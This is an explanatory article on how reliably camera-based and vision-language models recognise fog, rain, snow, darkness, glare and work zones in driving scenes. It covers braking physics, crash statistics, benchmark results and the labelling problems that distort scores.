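# How reliably vision models recognise weather, light and roadworks in driving scenes, and why it matters for safety

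## The scene cues a driving system must read

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Such a system has to detect other road users. It also has to recognise scene cues, which are facts about the driving situation as a whole that should change how the car drives, such as fog, night or a lane closure.

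A driver on a motorway at night, in steady rain, approaches a stretch where one lane is coned off for resurfacing. The driver watches the lorry ahead and the car in the mirror, but also notices that the road is wet, that the headlights have limited reach, and that reflections hide some of the lane markings. A sign gives a lower speed limit, an arrow board points traffic to one side, and the cones override the painted lane. The works vehicle behind the cones is not about to pull away, and there may be people on foot beside it.

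In *ContextVLM*, Sural, Naren and Rajkumar list 24 conditions that a driving system should recognise. Eight concern weather and light, and the rest include tunnels, heavy traffic, unpaved ground and construction zones. Each is either present or absent, so there are 2²⁴ possible combinations, more than 16 million. Some make no sense, such as a sandstorm with snow, but too many remain for anyone to collect training pictures of them all.

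### How an image becomes a manoeuvre

Engineers usually divide the work of driving into perception and planning. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, which might include a lorry 60 metres ahead, a lane line to the left and a row of cones. Planning uses this description to choose a path and a speed. Other parts of the system include localisation, which works out where the car is, and control, which turns the chosen path into steering and braking.

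In a modular system, engineers build these parts separately, and each passes its output to the next in a form that people can inspect. If the car drives into the cones, an engineer can check whether perception missed them or planning chose a bad path around them. An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one neural network, trained to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Fog may change the network's output, for instance because drivers in the training recordings slowed down in it, but there may be no "foggy" label inside the network to check. The developer then has to infer from the car's behaviour whether the fog had any effect. Many designs fall between these two, but tests that score a model's labels apply most directly to modular systems, which are also the ones Sural and colleagues have in mind.

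Within perception, four kinds of model can supply information about the scene.

| Model | Takes in | Puts out | Possible output on the wet motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | An image | A list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score | Fourteen cones, one arrow board, two lorries |
| Segmentation network | An image | A class for every pixel, or an outline of each object | The exact area of open road, and the area behind the cones |
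| Scene classifier | An image | A score for each label, for the image as a whole | Night 0.98, rain 0.91 |
| Vision-language model (VLM) | An image and a question or instruction in words | Text | "Yes", to the question whether a lane is closed |

The first three normally work from a list of classes fixed before training. A VLM has no such list, so a developer can ask about a new condition by writing a new question. ContextVLM, built by Sural and colleagues, uses a VLM in this way as a classifier. It pairs each frame from the front camera with a list of questions, one per condition. The VLM breaks the question into tokens (words or pieces of words in numerical form), extracts features from the image, relates the two and answers yes or no. The conditions that get a "yes" make up the list of the car's current conditions. When the question is about night, the researchers think the sky at the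 top of the picture probably influences the answer. On a small graphics card the system needed 10.5 milliseconds per question, so asking all 24 in turn would take about a quarter of a second.

A driving system needs more than an object detector's boxes to read a scene cue. For *ROADWork Dataset*, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) assembled 7,416 images from 18 US cities to study work zones, meaning stretches of road with roadworks and the temporary signs, cones, barriers or vehicles that mark them. They outlined 15 types of object, described each scene in words, and tagged it with the weather, the time of day, how the works altered the road and whether the work zone was active. The activity tag matters because a detector can correctly find a cone in a car park where nobody is working and no lane is closed. Although the researchers had looked for work zones, only about 80% of the images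 had the "active" tag.

### What a scene cue is for

A driving system can use scene cues to judge how far to trust the rest of its perception. Fog hides objects from a camera, so an object detector's report of an empty road is weaker evidence in fog than on a clear morning. A system that recognises fog can give more weight to radar, and one that recognises darkness can rely more on lidar, which emits its own light. Sural and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks combining camera, radar and lidar detected objects significantly better when they had information about night, rain or snow.

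Rain would lower the right speed even for a system with perfect perception. The distance a car needs to brake to a stop is roughly *d = v² / (2μg)*, where *v* is its speed, *μ* the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a plausible dry-asphalt friction of 0.7, the car needs about 66 metres. If rain lowers the friction to 0.4, it needs about 115 metres. Both distances exclude reaction time. To keep the dry braking distance on that wet road, the car would have to slow down by about 24%. Human drivers seem to slow down less than that. *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, a page of statistics from the US Federal Highway Administration, reports that heavy rain lowers average motorway speed by 3% to 16%. The friction values here are only illustrative, but the direction of the comparison suggests that a system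 trained to copy human speeds would also copy a smaller safety margin in the wet.

Darkness also limits safe speed, because a car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. FHWA's *Lighting*, a fact sheet on road lighting, warns that a car at higher speeds may not be able to stop in time once its headlights reveal a hazard. The table in which Sural and colleagues match conditions to parts of the system therefore looks too narrow. It lists perception as the most relevant part for all eight weather and light conditions and leaves out planning, although rain and night affect safe speed however well the cameras work.

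Work zones mostly change the path a car must take. The cones and barriers do not follow the lane layout, ordinary traffic rules may not apply, and temporary rules can change from minute to minute. Ghosh and colleagues show a sequence in which a worker holds up a STOP sign and then, as a truck passes, turns it to SLOW. An object detector could find a worker and a sign in every frame, but the car may go only after the sign has turned. The safety recalls of Waymo's robotaxis are relevant because they involved errors of this general kind, where the car's path or speed did not suit the scene.

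The third use is to decide whether the car should be driving itself. Every driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), usually defined as in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes that definition as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The ODD describes what the engineers intended, so including a condition in it doesn't prove that the car handles that condition well.

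Some ODDs are narrow. ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development, gives the example of a system limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. Rain alone would rule it out on the motorway described above. Standardland's *ODD*, an entry in a vocabulary of standards terms, describes a system for slow traffic on access-controlled motorways in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Both the rain and the cones would rule that system out. When the conditions stop holding, the vehicle has to reach a safe state. According to the safety guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, it can hand control back to a human driver or bring itself to a minimum risk condition. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has only the second option, which in practice often means pulling over and stopping.

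All of this depends on the system detecting the change. If heavy fog lies outside the ODD, the car may have to detect the fog with the same cameras whose view is obscured by it. Degradation detection, a system's ability to detect when its sensors see poorly, is the subject of the US federal defect investigation into Tesla.

### Scoring a model

Suppose a test set has 1,000 driving images, 50 of which show a work zone. A model flags 60 images as showing one, and 40 of those do.

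- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The model was right about 40 work zones and 930 ordinary roads, so its accuracy is 97%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds. It found 40 of 50 work zones, so its recall is 80%.
- Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are right. Of its 60 alarms 40 were right, so its precision is 67%.
- Zero-shot testing means testing a model on a task without having trained it on examples of that task. A developer who asks a general-purpose VLM "Is it foggy?", without first training it on driving images labelled for fog, is testing it zero-shot.

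Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. A model that never reported a work zone would still score 95% on the same images. Long lists of yes-or-no questions create a similar problem. A picture of a sunny city street might warrant a "yes" to six of the 24 conditions in ContextVLM (daytime, sunny, outdoors, paved road, visible lane markings, city), so a program that always answered "no" would be 75% accurate on it. Recall and precision are more informative for rare cues.

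There is also a tradeoff between missed roadworks and false alarms. A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and its user must choose the minimum score that counts. When Ghosh and colleagues searched hours of video for roadworks, they set this threshold at only 25%, which gave them high recall but low precision, and then picked out 5,078 suitable images by hand. A car on the road has nobody to check its detections, so a low threshold makes it brake for nonexistent closures, while a high one makes it miss some real closures and drive into them.

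"Zero-shot" means that the model was not trained on the particular task with its particular labels. But the VLMs in ContextVLM learned from millions of captioned pictures, many from the web, and some of those very likely showed fog, snow and traffic cones.

### Crashes in bad weather, darkness and work zones

Human drivers in the US had nearly 745,000 crashes a year in bad weather on average from 2019 to 2023, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). These made up 12% of all crashes and killed 3,807 people a year, 9% of all road deaths. Rain accounts for 77% of the bad-weather crashes. Fog, smoke, dust and blowing snow account for only 4% of the bad-weather crashes but 13% of the bad-weather deaths. There are about 15 deaths per 1,000 crashes in these low-visibility conditions, compared with 5 in rain.

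These figures count only crashes that happened during bad weather. An older edition, FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, also counted crashes on slick roads under a clear sky, and its shares for 2005 to 2014 were much higher, at 22% of crashes and 16% of deaths. The periods differ, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. The older definition is arguably more useful for a driving system, because a wet road lengthens braking distance even after the rain stops.

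For fatal crashes there is a finer breakdown. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, sorts those of 2024 by weather and light together:

| Weather | Daylight | Dark, but lighted | Dark | Dawn, dusk or unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14,578 | 7,042 | 8,569 | 1,441 | 31,630 |
| Rain | 938 | 631 | 759 | 127 | 2,455 |
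| Snow or sleet | 167 | 54 | 117 | 27 | 365 |
| Other bad weather | 131 | 64 | 208 | 45 | 448 |
| Unknown | 572 | 199 | 423 | 205 | 1,399 |
| Total | 16,386 | 7,990 | 10,076 | 1,845 | 36,297 |

Half of all fatal crashes (18,066) happened in the dark, and 9% in rain, snow or other bad weather. Of the fatal crashes in rain, 57% happened in the dark, compared with 49% of those in normal weather. Coping with daytime rain and dry nights does not show that a model can cope with rain at night.

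FHWA's *2026 National Work Zone Awareness Week* (2026) reports that 850 people died in 763 fatal work zone crashes in 2024, and that more than half of the crashes happened at night. The National Safety Council's *Work Zones* estimates that another 42,094 people were injured. These figures cover the approaches to work zones and the exits from them, so they can include a crash in the queue before the first cone.

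None of these figures shows that the weather, darkness or roadworks caused the crash. Night is the clearest example. According to FHWA, Americans drive only a quarter of their miles at night, and the death rate per mile is about three times the daytime rate. But the people on the road at night also differ. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) reports that 31% of drivers in fatal crashes at night were over the legal alcohol threshold of .08, compared with 10% by day, though NHTSA cautions that a drunk driver's involvement does not mean alcohol caused the crash. Among car occupants who died at night, 56% wore no seat belt, compared with 41% by day, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Because alcohol does not impair a computer, the threefold rate is a poor predictor of how much more dangerous night would be for an automated car.

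The federal counts give crashes in rain but not miles driven in rain, so nobody can tell from them whether 9% of deaths is a high or low share. FHWA estimates that traffic on main urban roads falls by 15% to 30% in bad weather. The people who still drive also go more slowly.

Speeding was a factor in 34% of fatal work-zone crashes in 2024, and 22% involved a rear-end collision. NHTSA's definition of speeding includes driving too fast for conditions, so the speeding figure may include drivers who missed the warning signs and reached the cones at an ordinary motorway speed, as well as drivers who saw the signs and ignored them.

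## How rain, fog, snow, darkness and glare degrade camera images

A camera records the light that reaches each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and these numbers are the only input to a perception model that works from images. Fog reduces contrast, especially for distant objects, rain distorts patches of the image, and snow covers features that drivers use to steer. Too little light reaches the sensor at night, and too much reaches it in glare. A network that works in one of these conditions may do badly in another.

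### Fog

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. They divert part of the light on its way from an object to the camera, and they also send daylight from other directions into the lens. Distant objects therefore look both fainter and whiter. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard optical model of fog, which combines the two effects:

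*I = J·t + A·(1 − t)*, with *t = exp(−βd)*

- *I* is the colour that the camera records at a pixel.
- *J* is the colour it would record there in clear air.
- *A* is the atmospheric light, which is the colour of the fog itself.
- *t* is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.
- *d* is the distance to the object in metres.
- *β* is the attenuation coefficient, in units of "per metre". Thicker fog has a larger *β*.

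The transmission *t* is also the share of contrast that survives. A pedestrian's dark coat and the grey wall just behind it are at practically the same distance, so they have practically the same *t*. Subtracting one pixel's equation from the other's removes *A* and leaves *I₁ − I₂ = t·(J₁ − J₂)*.

Meteorological visibility is the distance at which *t* has fallen to 5%, so *β* = 2.996 / visibility. At a visibility of 100 metres, *β* is about 0.03 per metre, and an object keeps 47% of its contrast at 25 metres, about 22% at 50 metres (exp(−1.5)) and 5% at 100 metres. At the braking distances worked out earlier for 108 km/h, an obstacle keeps 14% of its contrast in the dry (66 metres) and 3% in the wet (115 metres).

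Given *A* and *t*, software could solve the equation for *J* and restore the clear picture. But the solution divides by *t*, so at 50 metres it would multiply the sensor's noise by about 4.5. In clear air the coat and the wall might differ by 40 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. In this fog they would differ by 9 levels at 50 metres and 2 at 100 metres, where noise can easily hide the difference. Sakaridis and colleagues ran three defogging programs on foggy pictures before passing them to a segmentation network, and found at best a marginal gain.

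The model assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that *A* is the same across the image. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because at night each street lamp and headlight lights its own patch of fog.

Researchers often use the formula to make test images, because real fog is hard to collect. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) cites a figure of only 0.01% for how much of typical driving in North America takes place in thick fog. To make Foggy Cityscapes, Sakaridis and colleagues started from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in clear weather. They estimated the distance to every pixel from pairs of images taken side by side, then applied the formula at five densities, with visibility from 600 metres down to 50. Only the fog changes, so a lower score on the foggy copy must come from the fog. The weakness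 of this method is that the fog can look unrealistic, as it did in sunny scenes with sharp shadows, which the researchers left out of the 550 images they selected for quality. They also collected Foggy Driving, a test set of 101 real foggy pictures.

### Rain, snow, darkness and glare

Falling rain acts partly like thin fog, and the nearest drops leave streaks in the image. A drop on the lens or windscreen can obscure a single object more than falling rain does. It acts as a small lens, replacing the patch behind it with a blurred view of another part of the scene. It may also stay for many frames, so the next image may not be any clearer.

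Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions, while a film of water reflects it more like a mirror. Wet roads therefore reflect headlights and signals as long streaks, which can hide painted lines. Rain also makes different surfaces look alike. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, note that segmentation networks easily confuse wet sidewalks with roads.

Falling snow briefly hides small parts of the view, while snow on the ground can cover lane markings and kerbs for hours or days. Even a sharp image won't show what is underneath. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) gives an example of a snowy street where annotators first left part of the ground unlabelled, and could label it as road only after looking at a photograph of the same place without snow.

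In darkness, the main problem is that few photons reach the sensor. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel receives *N* of them on average, the count varies by about √*N*. That is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but amplifies the variation too. A longer exposure collects more light but causes more motion blur. In a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a 40-degree view, the image of a pedestrian crossing 20 metres away at 1.5 metres per second moves by about 6 pixels during a 30-millisecond exposure, compared with 0.2 pixels during a 1-millisecond daytime exposure. The car's own motion adds to this blur.

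Glare exposes the camera to too much light. Each pixel has a maximum value, and once a low sun or an oncoming headlight pushes a pixel to that value, more light does not change it. Red and green signals may then both appear white, and no processing of that single frame can tell them apart. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen, creating a pale haze that reduces contrast much as fog does. Night driving often combines glare with darkness, because an exposure long enough to show the dark verge will saturate the pixels that capture headlights.

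### How much detection and segmentation suffer

Segmentation papers usually report mean intersection over union (mIoU). Suppose people fill 100 pixels of an image, and a network labels 100 pixels as "person", 80 of them correctly. The overlap is 80 pixels and the union is 120, so the score for that class is 80/120, or 67%. The mIoU is the average over all classes. Detection papers often report mAP50, a form of mean average precision. It combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, then averages over the classes. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the annotators' box is at least 50%.

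ACDC became the standard test of segmentation in bad weather. Its 4,006 real images come from drives in Switzerland and are split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow, with no category for glare. Each recording contains only one of these conditions, in an intense form. The researchers also drove the same routes in clear daylight and matched the two sets of images by GPS. Annotating each image took 3.3 hours on average.

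HRNet, then a leading segmentation network, scored 80.4% on clear Cityscapes images. In the first tests on ACDC, the version trained on Cityscapes scored only 35.3% overall and 20.6% at night. Training HRNet on ACDC's 1,600 training images raised its ACDC score to 75.0%. This suggests that most of the loss came from unfamiliarity with bad weather, and much less from information missing in the images. Night was a partial exception, because HRNet still scored only 65.3% on night images after this training.

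Networks can now make up most of that loss without labelled pictures of bad weather. Li and colleagues started from DINOv3, a large image model pretrained on web pictures, and trained it on labelled clear images and unlabelled ACDC images. The resulting network reached 75.7% on ACDC, compared with 45.7% for the best comparable method in 2021. Before the researchers added their training step, the DINOv3 network still sometimes confused sky with road in fog and snow. They suspect their method helps less on very dark nights, when sky and vegetation look alike.

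Many of these comparisons are flawed because the clear score comes from a different dataset, with other streets and another camera. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) avoids this by using ACDC's clear images as the baseline. In its tests, REIN, a recent network trained only on clear images, lost at most 2 points in daytime bad weather but 21 points at night. Training on all the conditions raised the night score by only 4 points.

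Detectors also lose the most accuracy at night. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large dashcam dataset, and tested them on ACDC. Relative to clear weather, mAP50 fell by 0% to 3% in fog, 16% to 24% in snow, 19% to 35% in rain and 50% to 63% at night. In *LiDSeg*, Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) added a small weather-resistant branch to existing segmentation networks, and their lowest score was also at night.

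All scores in this table come from real images, in per cent:

| Source | Network and training | Score | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021 | HRNet, clear images only | mIoU | 80.4 | 38.4 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 20.6 |
| Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021 | HRNet, ACDC | mIoU | – | 74.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 65.3 |
| *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, 2025 | REIN, clear images only | mIoU | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
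| *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, 2025 | REIN, all conditions | mIoU | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |
| Leta and colleagues, 2026 | LiDSeg, synthetic fog and ACDC | mIoU | – | 74.0 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 64.6 |
| Mahin and colleagues, 2026 | YOLO11m, clear images only | mAP50 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |

The REIN scores come from ACDC's small validation set and the other segmentation scores from its test set, so small differences between them mean little. LiDSeg matches HRNet's overall score from 2021 with a network about 40% smaller, but it does no better at night. Leta and colleagues think this is because fog, rain and snow change an image fairly uniformly, which their method relies on, while darkness brings noise and patchy artificial light.

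Mahin and colleagues took their clear images and bad-weather images from different datasets, so part of the loss they report may come from the change of country and camera. They also list 1,661 rain images, although ACDC has only 1,000. The largest losses at night were for trucks, at 73% to 91%, but the night set contains only 22 trucks. The result for people is more reliable because it is based on 829 examples. YOLO11m found 55% of the people in clear daylight but only 36% at night, while its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, hardly changed (75% and 74%).

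### Why fog can look harmless

It seems odd that fog, which removes so much contrast, barely lowers these networks' scores. Bijelic and colleagues had found a similar result earlier. They drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland to collect the dataset now known as Seeing Through Fog, and added recordings from a fog chamber. Their camera-only detector, trained in clear weather, scored 75.8% for cars on clear roads and 78.3% in real dense fog (visibility below 100 metres), while the lidar-only score fell from 57% to 25%. The researchers warn that a score can rise because the scenes get simpler, for instance when there are fewer vehicles and fewer of them hide one another.

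An average score can also hide which objects are most affected. A car 15 metres away remains visible in fog, while a distant pedestrian is both small and faint. One ACDC experiment trained and tested a network called DeepLabv3+ separately in each condition. The network's average score over all classes was higher in fog (68.7%) than at night (59.2%), but its score for people was lower in fog (53.5%) than at night (67.4%).

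Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog to clear images, so the traffic stays the same. In Leta and colleagues' comparison, ordinary segmentation networks lost between 13 and 22 points when fog cut visibility to about 150 metres. Extra training alone did not solve the problem, since two slightly enlarged networks trained on the same foggy images still lost 14 and 20 points. LiDSeg lost less than 3. During training, its added branch learns to reconstruct the clear image from the foggy one, which pushes the network towards features that fog does not change. The part that produces the reconstruction is then removed, so it adds no processing time in the car.

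LiDSeg scored 74% in synthetic fog, but only between 50% and 54% on two small sets of real foggy pictures that it had not trained on. These scores were still higher than those of the older methods in the comparison. Different cameras and streets probably explain part of the drop, but a good result in synthetic fog is not enough to predict performance in real fog.

### Reflective clothing at night

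Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether more light on a pedestrian helps a camera at night. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, applies the brakes when the system detects an imminent collision. The researchers drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints and along the limbs.

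The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. When the mannequin wore reflective strips, the Honda and the Mazda never slowed down, whatever the street lighting. The Honda did not brake for the reflective jacket either. Both cars braked in some trials when the mannequin wore plain black, and under the brighter street lighting the Mazda cut its speed by 84% on average. The Subaru stopped in time in every trial but one, in which the mannequin was wearing the strips.

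Human drivers usually find such strips helpful, because the moving joints reveal a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' systems may have failed to combine the bright strips into a human shape. If so, the cause was an unfamiliar appearance rather than too little light, since the strips reflected more light than the black clothes. This would fit the ACDC results, in which unfamiliar images caused much of the loss.

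The finding matters for road workers because they work on foot beside traffic in clothing that also has reflective strips. But the test was small and did not include real work clothing, which has its strips on bright fluorescent fabric that might preserve the outline of the body.

The motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested braking systems in cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years at 25 mph (40 km/h), using a pedestrian dummy in either ordinary clothes or an outfit that met ANSI Class 3, a US standard for high-visibility clothing. AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) reports that the systems avoided 60% of nighttime collisions, up from none in 2019. At night, the high-visibility outfit's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news item on the study. Newer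 systems are much better at night overall, but the problem doesn't seem to be limited to strips on black clothes.

### Naming the fog and finding the pedestrian

A scene classifier can recognise fog from the whole image, including the pale sky, the missing horizon and the buildings that fade with distance. A pedestrian 50 metres away, seen through the 40-degree camera described above, is about 90 pixels tall and 26 wide, or roughly 0.1% of a 1,920 by 1,024 pixel image. When visibility is 100 metres, those pixels also lose 78% of their contrast. Thicker fog generally makes the label "fog" easier to get right but the pedestrian harder to find. A model can therefore label the fog correctly and still miss the pedestrian, so a high score for weather recognition is not evidence of good detection in that weather.

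A correct label is still useful because it lets the system adjust its confidence threshold. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested this on an existing, unmodified detector, looking for thresholds at which it would miss no more than 20% of objects. With a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought misses back to the 20% target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to act on. On real images of fog, rain, snow and sand from another dataset, the same approach produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. However, it depends on a correct label, and the researchers' own camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

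The detector's confidence scores are not a dependable warning either. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, the three YOLO detectors remained well calibrated at night, meaning their confidence closely matched how often their boxes were right, but they found only 25% to 36% of the people. Calibration is measured on the boxes a detector reports, so it doesn't account for missed pedestrians, and Taylor and colleagues note that a miss "leaves no trace at run time".

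## How test sets label weather and light, and what a score means

Developers count a model's misses by testing it on images that people have already labelled for weather and light. The score depends on the model, but also on which labels the annotators could choose from, how they applied them, and how often each condition occurs in the test set.

### Where the labels come from

BDD100K, the dashcam collection on which Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors, is a common source of such labels. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, started from 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, which tens of thousands of drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the US had uploaded. The frame at the tenth second of each video carries one label for the weather, one for the type of scene and one for the time of day. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*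 (2026), a study of how detectors behave in different conditions, gives the counts for the 69,863 labelled training images:

| Weather label | Daytime | Dawn or dusk | Night | Time undefined | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12,454 | 2,004 | 22,884 | 2 | 37,344 | 53.5% |
| Overcast | 7,551 | 1,147 | 72 | 0 | 8,770 | 12.6% |
| Undefined | 7,029 | 527 | 442 | 121 | 8,119 | 11.6% |
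| Snowy | 2,862 | 436 | 2,249 | 2 | 5,549 | 7.9% |
| Rainy | 2,522 | 328 | 2,208 | 12 | 5,070 | 7.3% |
| Partly cloudy | 4,262 | 570 | 49 | 0 | 4,881 | 7.0% |
| Foggy | 48 | 15 | 67 | 0 | 130 | 0.2% |

The BDD100K validation set, on which researchers usually report scores, has 13 foggy images among 10,000. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left fog out of its BDD100K test because there were so few foggy images. A model that misses a fifth of all foggy images would have a 5.5% chance of finding all 13.

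About 82% of the night images have the label "clear", compared with 34% of the daytime images, and only 72 of nearly 28,000 night images have the label "overcast". Clouds do not disappear at sunset, so presumably the annotators could not see them against a black sky and chose "clear" when no rain or snow was falling. A model trained on these labels will tend to learn that nights are clear, and a test that uses the same labels will count that answer as correct.

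*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes whole scenes instead of single frames. The researchers hand-picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore, looking for heavy traffic, construction sites, rare objects and varied weather and light. Annotators wrote one caption per scene, and users can find rainy scenes by searching the captions for "rain". Of the 40,000 frames with detailed annotations, 19.4% show rain and 11.6% show night. Because the researchers chose scenes they found interesting, these shares don't measure how often a car in either city meets rain.

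Newer datasets have more detailed labels. Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*, released 503,875 frames from 227 public videos, with labels in twelve fields, including precipitation, ground condition, visibility, glare and water on the windscreen. Three annotators labelled every frame, and the majority decided each label. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) draws on K-Radar, a set of real drives in bad weather recorded with camera, lidar and radar. VLMs proposed labels for how clear each sensor's view was. Annotators with PhD-level training then checked the resulting multiple-choice questions and passed between 97% and almost 100% of them. Checking is faster than labelling from scratch, but checkers who have seen a proposed answer may be more willing to accept it when it is borderline.

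In a simulator, the program sets the weather, so nobody has to judge it. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated dataset with graded fog, describes SHIFT as the largest such benchmark made with the driving simulator CARLA, with more than 2.5 million frames and continuously varying weather. Virtual KITTI 2 has 16,740 computer-generated images, in versions that *Robust Onion* (2026) lists as clean, fog, rain, overcast, morning and sunset. If the model under test answers in words, somebody still has to decide how much simulated rain counts as "rainy".

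### Images with more than one defensible label

BDD100K allows only one weather value per image. A grey sky with drizzle could be "overcast" or "rainy", and a still image may not show the drops. The dataset also has no field for the road surface, so an image of a road that is still wet an hour after a shower can be labelled "clear". Ouattara and colleagues avoid both problems by labelling the sky, the precipitation and the ground separately.

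Dusk turns into night gradually, so annotators need a rule for separating the two. A dataset with exact times and positions could use the sun's height relative to the horizon. But a lit high street and an unlit lane would still look very different on camera at the same moment.

Snow causes a more serious conflict. In *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models*, Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2025) found that BDD100K labels a scene "snowy" when snow lies on the ground, whereas they used that label only for falling snow. One of their own images had snow beside the road and raindrops on the lens. They labelled it "rainy", but most of the models they tested answered "snowy". They also report that BDD100K often marks overcast and night scenes as "undefined". The counts above suggest that this is mainly a daytime problem, since 19% of daytime images but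 fewer than 2% of night images have undefined weather.

*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports a similar conflict on Seeing Through Fog, the northern European dataset from Bijelic and colleagues. Of 200 frames labelled "clear", the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B called 53 snowy. The paper suggests that snow already on the ground caused some of these disagreements. The model's error rate on clear frames is 27% under the dataset's convention, but could be much lower under BDD100K's.

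Giving a whole clip a single label adds another kind of error, because every frame gets that label even if conditions change. At nuScenes' average speed of 16 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in 20 seconds, so the weather will rarely change within a scene. At 108 km/h it would cover 600 metres, enough to leave a shower or enter a tunnel.

People cannot label some images reliably. *Near real-time map building with multi-class image set labelling* (2020) describes sorting about 20,000 road images by surface condition. People could not classify 1,108 of them because of darkness, blur or doubt about whether the road was wet or icy. A test that leaves out such images is easier than real driving. In *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025), Sutter, Sulia and colleagues kept poor images among the 21,653 they labelled from 45 roadside cameras in New York State, and the labellers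 consulted weather-station data when an image was unclear. This probably makes the labels more accurate, but a model working from the image alone may be marked wrong for missing something the image does not show.

### How far annotators agree

The share of images on which two annotators agree can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose each annotator labels 90% of images "clear" and 10% "rainy". Even if they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

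*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agreed on 90% of these images, their kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

How well people agree depends heavily on what they have to judge. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), kappa was 0.93 for whether a stop sign was present, 0.69 for traffic density and only 0.33 for visibility at intersections. *StreetSurfaceVis* (2024) reports a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.96 for the type of road surface and 0.74 for its quality, after excluding images that any annotator had flagged or discarded. Neither study measured agreement on weather, but people probably disagree more about light fog and dusk than about the presence of a stop sign, because fog and dusk are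 matters of degree, like visibility and surface quality.

*AnchorReasoning* (2026) compared a vision-language model's weather labels with human labels on 7,450 driving frames and found 83.6% agreement. It treats this as agreement rather than accuracy because the human labels may be ambiguous.

*Increasing the Reproducibility and Replicability of Supervised AI/ML* (Wirz, Sutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers in the Earth sciences typically label data by personal judgement and document little of how they do it. It recommends a method from social science, in which labellers follow a written codebook with rules for ambiguous cases and researchers measure how consistently the labellers apply it. Sutter and colleagues published such a codebook for their road images. If a test has no codebook, a model that scores two points higher than another may only be matching the labellers' habits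 better.

### Why rare conditions distort scores

Rivera and colleagues list two networks trained on BDD100K that reach 77%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "clear" would be right 53% of the time on BDD100K's validation set.

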